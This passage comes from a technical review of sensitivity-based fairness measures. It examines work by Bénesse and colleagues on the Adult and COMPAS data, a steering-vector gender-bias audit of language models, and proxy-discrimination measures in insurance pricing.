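The appendix uses methods by the statistician Sourav Chatterjee and his co-author Mona Azadkia that need only the recorded data. For the ordinary index, one sorts people by S and pairs each person with the next in order. The two have nearly the same S, so they can replace a simulated pair that shares it. For the independent index, one finds two neighbours for each person i: N(i), the person with the most similar X, and M(i), the person most similar in S and X together. If R_i is the rank of person i's output, the numerator of the index is

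(1/n²) Σ [min(R_i, R_M(i)) − min(R_i, R_N(i))]

The sum is positive if outputs match more closely when the neighbours also have a similar S.

These estimates converge to the right value as the sample grows, but they can be poor in samples of realistic size. If N(i) and M(i) are the same person, that person's term is exactly 0. In a file with many features, adding one more often leaves the nearest neighbour unchanged, which pushes the estimated index toward 0 whether or not the feature matters. The neighbours also depend on units, since recording working time in minutes instead of hours would give it far more weight. Researchers are still working on confidence intervals for rank methods. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini, 2026) studies how much such estimates vary from sample to sample.

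For their two real datasets, Bénesse and colleagues made two further approximations, which they mention in the journal version but not in the preprint. They added noise to binary variables to make them continuous, and they described the dependence between variables with a Gaussian copula. The copula converts each variable to a normal scale and summarises each pair by a single correlation. It misses relationships that change direction, such as working hours that rise with age in early adulthood and fall toward retirement.

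The noise can matter even more. If an analyst adds noise to a yes/no output, but too little to mix up the two answers, the Cramér–von Mises index equals its correct value multiplied by 2p(1−p), where p is the approval rate. The result is half the correct value when p is 50% and about 36% of it when p is 24%. Bénesse and colleagues do not specify whether they added noise to outputs as well as inputs. If they did, the values would be too low, but the ranking of the attributes would stay the same because every index shrinks by the same factor.

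### Income in the Adult data

For the Adult data, which cover 14 attributes, Bénesse and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains, education, age and occupation stand out on the independent index. Age has the largest gap between its two indices, which they attribute to its correlation with most other features, such as education and marital status. Sex also has a clear gap, and they conclude that sex acts largely through other features. Race has a lower index than sex.

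If another column revealed sex, the independent index would be 0 for any classifier, and the gap for sex would mean little. The raw Adult file has a column with the values "husband" and "wife". Bénesse and colleagues used the data preparation from *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020), which removes strong redundancies between variables.

Besse and colleagues measure bias with the disparate impact ratio and object that researchers often report such measures without statistical control. The estimated ratio can be unstable when one group is small. Their 95% confidence intervals for the ratio are 0.34 to 0.37 for sex and 0.54 to 0.63 for ethnic origin. Both lie well below 0.8, the threshold that a Californian commission introduced in 1971. The intervals do not overlap, which supports the finding that the disparity is greater for sex.

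The Sobol' index exaggerates the contrast between sex and ethnic origin because it also depends on group size. About a third of the people in the data are women, a seventh are non-white, and 24% have a high income. With ratios from the middle of the two intervals, the parity index is about 0.047 for sex and 0.008 for ethnic origin. If there were as many non-white people as women, the index for ethnic origin would be 0.016.

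### Recidivism in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and published the data in 2016. For 7,214 defendants, Bénesse and colleagues find that age and the number of previous crimes influence the score, while race and gender have indices near 0. They conclude that the algorithm appears fair. When they compare the predictions with actual reoffending over two years, race becomes influential, and they take this to confirm the bias ProPublica had reported.

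The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fit this account badly. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives its results for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and the Sobol' indices for race calculated from the counts.

| Outcome | Black defendants | White defendants | Index of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% | 0.055 |
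| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% | 0.014 |
| Received a wrong prediction | 36.2% | 33.0% | 0.001 |
| Scored 5 or more but did not reoffend (share of non-reoffenders) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 0.040 (with the row below) |
| Scored 5 or more and reoffended (share of reoffenders) | 72.0% | 52.3% | |

Race has an index of 0.055 for the prediction. This is higher than the index for sex in the Adult data, where Bénesse and colleagues consider its influence important. Their index covers every level of the score, not only the division at 5, but ProPublica found that the overall distributions differed, with white defendants clustered at low scores and Black defendants spread evenly. Differences in data preparation may explain part of the discrepancy.

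In the table, race explains almost none of the variation in whether a prediction is wrong, which is the opposite of what Bénesse and colleagues report. ProPublica objected to the kind of error COMPAS made, because it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. An index of total errors cannot show this difference because the two kinds of error offset each other. The difference appears in the index for equality of odds, which compares people with the same outcome and has a value of 0.040.

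Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, now called Equivant, rejected ProPublica's conclusion. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the analysis ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. These rates explain some of the disparity in predictions, since a perfect predictor would have a parity index of 0.014, but that is only a quarter of the predictions' 0.055. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's two-year files include too many people who reoffended. This mistake affects error rates within each outcome less than it affects overall reoffending rates.

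Bénesse and colleagues also report that every independent index for the score is 0, and they infer that COMPAS does not rely on any single variable. If every combination of feature values could occur, indices that were all 0 would mean that the features explained nothing about the score. But age and previous crimes clearly explain some of it, so either some features are redundant or the estimates are too low.

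Redundant columns are a plausible cause of the zeros. *Predicting Crime*, a data-analysis exercise, loads the public file, whose 53 columns include date of birth, age in years and age band. If an analysis included all three, each would have an independent index of 0 even if age alone determined the score. Using a separate column for each value of a category has the same effect, because any one column can be worked out from the others. Bénesse and colleagues do not list the columns they used, and the nearest-neighbour problem could also produce zeros.

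An independent index of 0 for race is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS treats similar defendants alike. In ProPublica's regression, however, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score after adjustment for previous crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. That result is not conclusive either, because the regression divided age into only three bands, so some of the remaining effect of age could appear as an effect of race.

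### Checking an audit of language models

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* uses Sobol' indices to check its audit method. Cyberey, Ji and Evans test for gender bias by changing a language model's internal representation of gender instead of the text it reads. This change might also disturb legitimate information, so they compared the indices of variables such as credit history and savings before and after it, using 1,000 loan applications and four models. Among the five most influential variables for each model, no index moved by more than 0.01. Stating the applicant's gender in the text moved them by up to 0.02, and adding a first name by up to 0.07. First-order indices of independent inputs cannot sum to more than 1, but the original indices of those five variables do so for three of the models, reaching 1.15 for one. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that some of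 the variables are correlated. Stable indices also show only that the variables kept their relative influence. If the intervention had halved the effect of every variable, all the indices would have stayed the same.

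## Insurance prices and proxy discrimination

Insurers charge more to people they expect to claim more, but many jurisdictions forbid them to base prices on certain attributes. European Union law, for example, prohibits gender discrimination in insurance. An insurer that leaves a prohibited attribute out of its model may still infer it from permitted features such as engine size or postcode. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues call this proxy discrimination and propose a way to measure it in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (2026).

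They adopt the parity index from *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* as their measure of "demographic unfairness", meaning any dependence of prices on the protected attribute. But they argue that such indices cannot capture proxy discrimination, because they describe the joint distribution of features and prices, whereas proxy discrimination concerns how an insurer derives its prices.

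The disparate-treatment index cannot detect proxy discrimination, because it is 0 for any price computed from X alone, as it is for the score 2X in the Gaussian model. Where the law bans the attribute as an input, every insurer that complies gets a 0, however closely the permitted features track the attribute.

### Distance from an admissible price

The new measure compares prices with expected claims. Let μ(x, s) be the expected cost of insuring a person with permitted features x and attribute s. An insurer that simply omits S from its model ends up with the expected cost given x alone, which Lindholm and colleagues call the unawareness price:

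μ(x) = Σ μ(x, s) P(s|x)

Each weight P(s|x) is the probability that a person with features x belongs to group s. The formula therefore contains a guess about S, even if nobody at the company intended one. The guess affects the price only if X carries information about S and cost differs between groups among people with the same X.

To remove the guess, the insurer can use weights that are the same for everyone. The same four researchers proposed this in 2022 under the name "discrimination-free price", usually with each group's share of the portfolio as its weight. In the 2026 paper they also accept a flat price, since it does not distinguish between policyholders at all, and any mixture of a flat price and a discrimination-free one. The measure then takes three steps:

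1. Estimate μ(x, s) from past claims.
2. Define the admissible prices as c + Σ v_s μ(x, s), where the fixed charge c and the weights v_s do not depend on x. No weight is negative, and together they sum to at most 1.
3. Find the admissible price closest to the actual price π, and divide the mean squared distance between the two by the variance of π.

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ v_s μ(X, s))²] / Var(π(X))

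PD lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only if the price is admissible. The parity index, by contrast, can be 0 even when prices depend on S.

### Three prices with the same parity index

In the paper's main example, X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, S is 0 or 1, the probability that S is 1 equals X, and the expected cost is 1/2 + X + S. People with a high X cost more on average because X itself raises the cost and because they are more likely to belong to the costlier group.

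The unawareness price is 1/2 + 2X. Half of its slope reflects the effect of X on cost, and half reflects the guess about S. Within each group, cost rises by 1 per unit of X, so an admissible price can rise by at most 1 per unit. The closest admissible price is 1 + X, and PD is Var(X) / Var(2X) = 1/4. For the steeper price 3X, the closest admissible price leaves 2X unexplained, so PD is Var(2X) / Var(3X) = 4/9.

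The parity index is 1/3 for all three prices. The average of X is 1/3 in one group and 2/3 in the other, so Var(E[X|S]) is 1/36, a third of Var(X). Rescaling X does not change that share. The total index is the same for all three prices too, at 0.356. The table also gives the average price in each group, which the paper does not report for all three.

| Price | Average, S = 0 | Average, S = 1 | Parity index | PD |
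|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + X | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 + 2X | 1.17 | 1.83 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3X | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| *Expected cost* | 0.83 | 2.17 | | |

All three prices bring in 1.50 per person, but the gap between the groups triples from 0.33 to 1.00. The parity index does not reflect this increase because it divides by the variance of the price, which grows in proportion to the squared gap. An auditor who also reported the gap in money would rank the three prices in the same order as PD, but the gap alone would not show how much of the difference comes from the effect of X on cost.

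The admissible price 1 + X removes the guess, but it charges people with S = 1 an average of 0.50 less than they cost and people with S = 0 an average of 0.50 more. Of the three prices, 3X has the highest PD but comes closest to each group's average cost.

### What else raises or lowers the measure

Proposition 2 of the paper states that multiplying a price by a positive constant leaves PD unchanged. The example contradicts this, because 3X is 1.5 times the unawareness price, minus a constant, yet the two prices have different PDs. Since the weights can sum to at most 1, scaling a price up can raise its PD and scaling it down can lower it. An insurer may scale a price up by adding a percentage to expected claims to cover expenses and profit. With a 30% loading, the admissible price 1 + X becomes 1.3 + 1.3X and its PD rises to 0.05, although the insurer has made no guess about S. An auditor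 should remove such a loading before computing PD.

Other departures from cost raise PD too. Even if X were independent of S, and so carried no information about S, the price 3X would still have a PD of 4/9. A price based on the last digit of a phone number would have a PD of 1, assuming the digit is unrelated to claims. Lindholm and colleagues defend results like the phone number one by arguing that price differences unrelated to claim costs must be undesirable. They may be, but PD then measures unjustified price variation in general, of which proxy discrimination is only one possible cause.

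PD can also be 0 when the insurer infers S. Suppose the cost formula stays the same, but the probability that S is 1 falls with X, as 0.75 − 0.5X. The unawareness price is then 1.25 + 0.5X. It rises more slowly with X than cost does within each group, because a higher X makes the cheaper group more likely. A slope of 0.5 is admissible, so PD is 0. Lindholm and colleagues get the same result for negative dependence in general and conclude that there is no proxy discrimination, but the price still depends on a guess about S.

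For unawareness prices, they mention a stricter version with no fixed charge and weights that sum to exactly 1. It does detect the guess, giving a value of 1 here, but it can exceed 1 for even flatter prices.

These cases weaken the contrast with the parity index. PD does not examine how an insurer derived its prices, and Lindholm and colleagues consider it crucial that PD works for any set of prices, including those from a black box. PD's real advantage is that it compares prices with the expected cost in each group.

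### Ethnicity in a motor portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues applied both measures to data from an anonymous multinational insurer. The data cover 165,511 policy-years of comprehensive motor insurance and 41,608 claims from around the turn of the century. The insurer recorded ethnicity for monitoring but did not use it in pricing. To protect the insurer, the paper identifies the five ethnic groups only by random numbers. Group 1, which has about 9% of the policy-years, made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups.

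A neural network estimated how often each policyholder would claim, and the researchers used its predictions as prices.

| Price | Parity index | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using ethnicity | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unawareness price | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free price | 0.0533 | 0 |

Ethnicity accounts for 6.4% of the variance of the unawareness price, and 5.3% once the price no longer implicitly infers ethnicity from other features. Most of the disparity therefore comes from differences between the groups in features that predict claims within each group. Lindholm and colleagues warn that a discrimination-free price will not always reduce the parity index, because avoiding proxy discrimination and achieving demographic parity are different goals.

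The PD of 0.00277 looks tiny partly because it is a ratio of squared quantities. Its square root is about 0.05, so prices typically differ from an admissible price by about 5% of the standard deviation of prices.

The effect is much larger for some people: PD is highest in group 1, with a sharp peak among drivers aged about 20. For some members of that group, the unawareness price is up to 0.06 claims a year above the closest admissible price, compared with a portfolio average of 0.25. The parity index is also highest for young drivers, at about 0.3 around age 20 and about 0.05 after 40. The discrimination-free price shows nearly the same pattern, so proxy discrimination explains little of the pattern in the parity index.

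Lindholm and colleagues use sensitivity analysis again to find the features responsible. They compute Sobol' indices for each permitted feature, with the difference between the unawareness price and the closest admissible price as the output. The paper omits the name of every feature except age, which makes a moderate contribution. Feature 17, which has five levels, makes the largest first-order contribution. Level 3 contains 17.1% of group 1 but only 0.6% to 1.8% of each other group. Given the sizes of the groups, about two thirds of the policies at level 3 therefore belong to group 1.

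Because the features are correlated, their Sobol' contributions do not add up to PD, but their Shapley effects do. Feature 17 again ranks first. The negative values for features 11 and 18 must be approximation errors, because a Shapley effect averages the extra variance that a feature explains when added to different sets of other features, and adding a feature never reduces the variance explained. The paper instead interprets these values as a sign that the two features mitigate proxy discrimination.

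### The data each measure needs

An auditor needs only prices and group labels to compute the parity index, while PD also requires claims records and a model that predicts costs accurately in every group. For cases where only some policies record the group label, Lindholm and colleagues point to their earlier neural network, which predicts both cost and group membership.

An error in the cost model carries over to PD. Suppose an auditor estimates that cost rises by 1.5 per unit of X within each group of the worked example, when the true figure is 1. The auditor then calculates the PD of the unawareness price as 1/16 instead of 1/4. Such errors are most likely in small groups, and in the motor data, group 2 made only 965 claims. The reported standard error for the PD of the unawareness price is about 0.00002, which seems too small to include the uncertainty from fitting the neural network.

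The choice also depends on what a regulator wants to prevent. The parity index suits a rule that average prices should not differ between groups. PD suits a rule that allows differences as long as they follow from costs within groups. The motor data show that such a rule can leave most of the disparity in place.

### Dividing a gap among features

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, also use sensitivity analysis to find the features responsible for bias, but they divide the gap in approval rates itself among them. They see the work of Bénesse and colleagues as a way to detect bias, and want to explain its source.

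Their method starts from a property of yes/no decisions. In a group with approval rate p, the variance of the decision is p(1−p), so dividing the variance by the refusal rate gives back p. The gap between two groups is therefore a difference between two scaled variances:

p₁ − p₂ = V₁ / (1−p₁) − V₂ / (1−p₂)

Ghosh and colleagues decompose the variance within each group, giving each feature and combination of features a share of V₁ and a share of V₂. A feature's fairness influence function is the difference between its two scaled shares. These values sum to the gap, and a negative value means that the feature narrows the gap.

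The paper's first example is a decision tree that grants health insurance based on fitness and income. It accepts 69.5% of young applicants and 16.5% of elderly ones, a gap of 0.53. The method attributes 0.355 of this gap to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the two together, and estimation error accounts for the small remainder. When the researchers lowered the income threshold for less fit applicants, the gap almost vanished and the amount attributed to income became −0.388.

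They also compared the method with SHAP on four public datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. SHAP is a popular tool that explains individual predictions with Shapley values. Nobody knows the true contribution of each feature in these datasets, so they checked how close the estimated contributions came to summing to the known gap. The table shows the median errors for Adult.

| Classifier | SHAP | Single features | Single features and pairs |
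|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.751 | 0.109 | 0.011 |
| Support vector machine | 0.963 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Decision tree | 0.027 | 0.146 | 0.081 |

SHAP did better on decision trees, for which it has a specialised version. Its error for logistic regression is suspiciously large, because two differences in approval rates can be at most 2 apart. The SHAP values were probably on another scale, such as log-odds, in which case the comparison shows little about accuracy.

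Ghosh and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. It predicted reoffending more often for non-Caucasian defendants, with a gap of 0.174. The number of previous crimes contributed about 0.1 to this gap. Sex and age contributed almost nothing separately but more in combination with each other and with other features.

Contributions that sum to the right total can still be wrong individually. Suppose credit scores have the same distribution among men and women, but a lender's model uses the form of address to set a higher threshold for women. It approves 80% of men and 40% of women. The form of address never varies within each group, so the credit score accounts for all the variance there. The credit score's influence is therefore 0.16/0.2 − 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, the whole gap, and the influence of the form of address is 0. Yet the gap would disappear if the lender ignored the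 form of address. The method attributes the gap to whatever makes decisions vary within each group, which may not be what causes it.

### Measures based on derivatives

Two insurance papers from 2026 use derivatives, which measure how a price responds to a small change in an input. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, write the unawareness price as Σ μ(x, s) P(s|x′) to separate the two roles of X. The derivative with respect to x measures a feature's direct effect on cost, while the derivative with respect to x′ measures its proxy effect, which works through the guess about S. When x′ equals x, the two effects sum to the slope of the price.

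For the unawareness price 1/2 + 2X, the direct and proxy effects are both 1. For the flatter price 1.25 + 0.5X, the direct effect is 1 and the proxy effect is −0.5, so this method detects the guess that PD misses. But it applies only to the unawareness price, so an auditor could not use it on an arbitrary list of prices.

Abootalebi and colleagues found weak proxy effects for gender in two insurance datasets. In one, with about 172,600 policies, they took 1,000 policyholders and changed one feature at a time. The direct effect changed premiums by a median of 9.6% of the average premium, and the proxy effect by 0.24%. They caution against generalising from this, since the motor study had found stronger effects for ethnicity.

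Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, use a derivative to set prices. They look for the smallest adjustment to the probabilities in the insurer's loss model that gives the price zero sensitivity to small changes in the protected attribute. The adjustment must also leave the expected loss unchanged for each group of people with the same permitted features. This second requirement appears to limit what the method can do about proxy discrimination. An insurer that charges exactly the expected loss would still charge the unawareness price, including the guess it contains. Only prices that depend on more than the expected loss, such as those with a margin for risk, could change.
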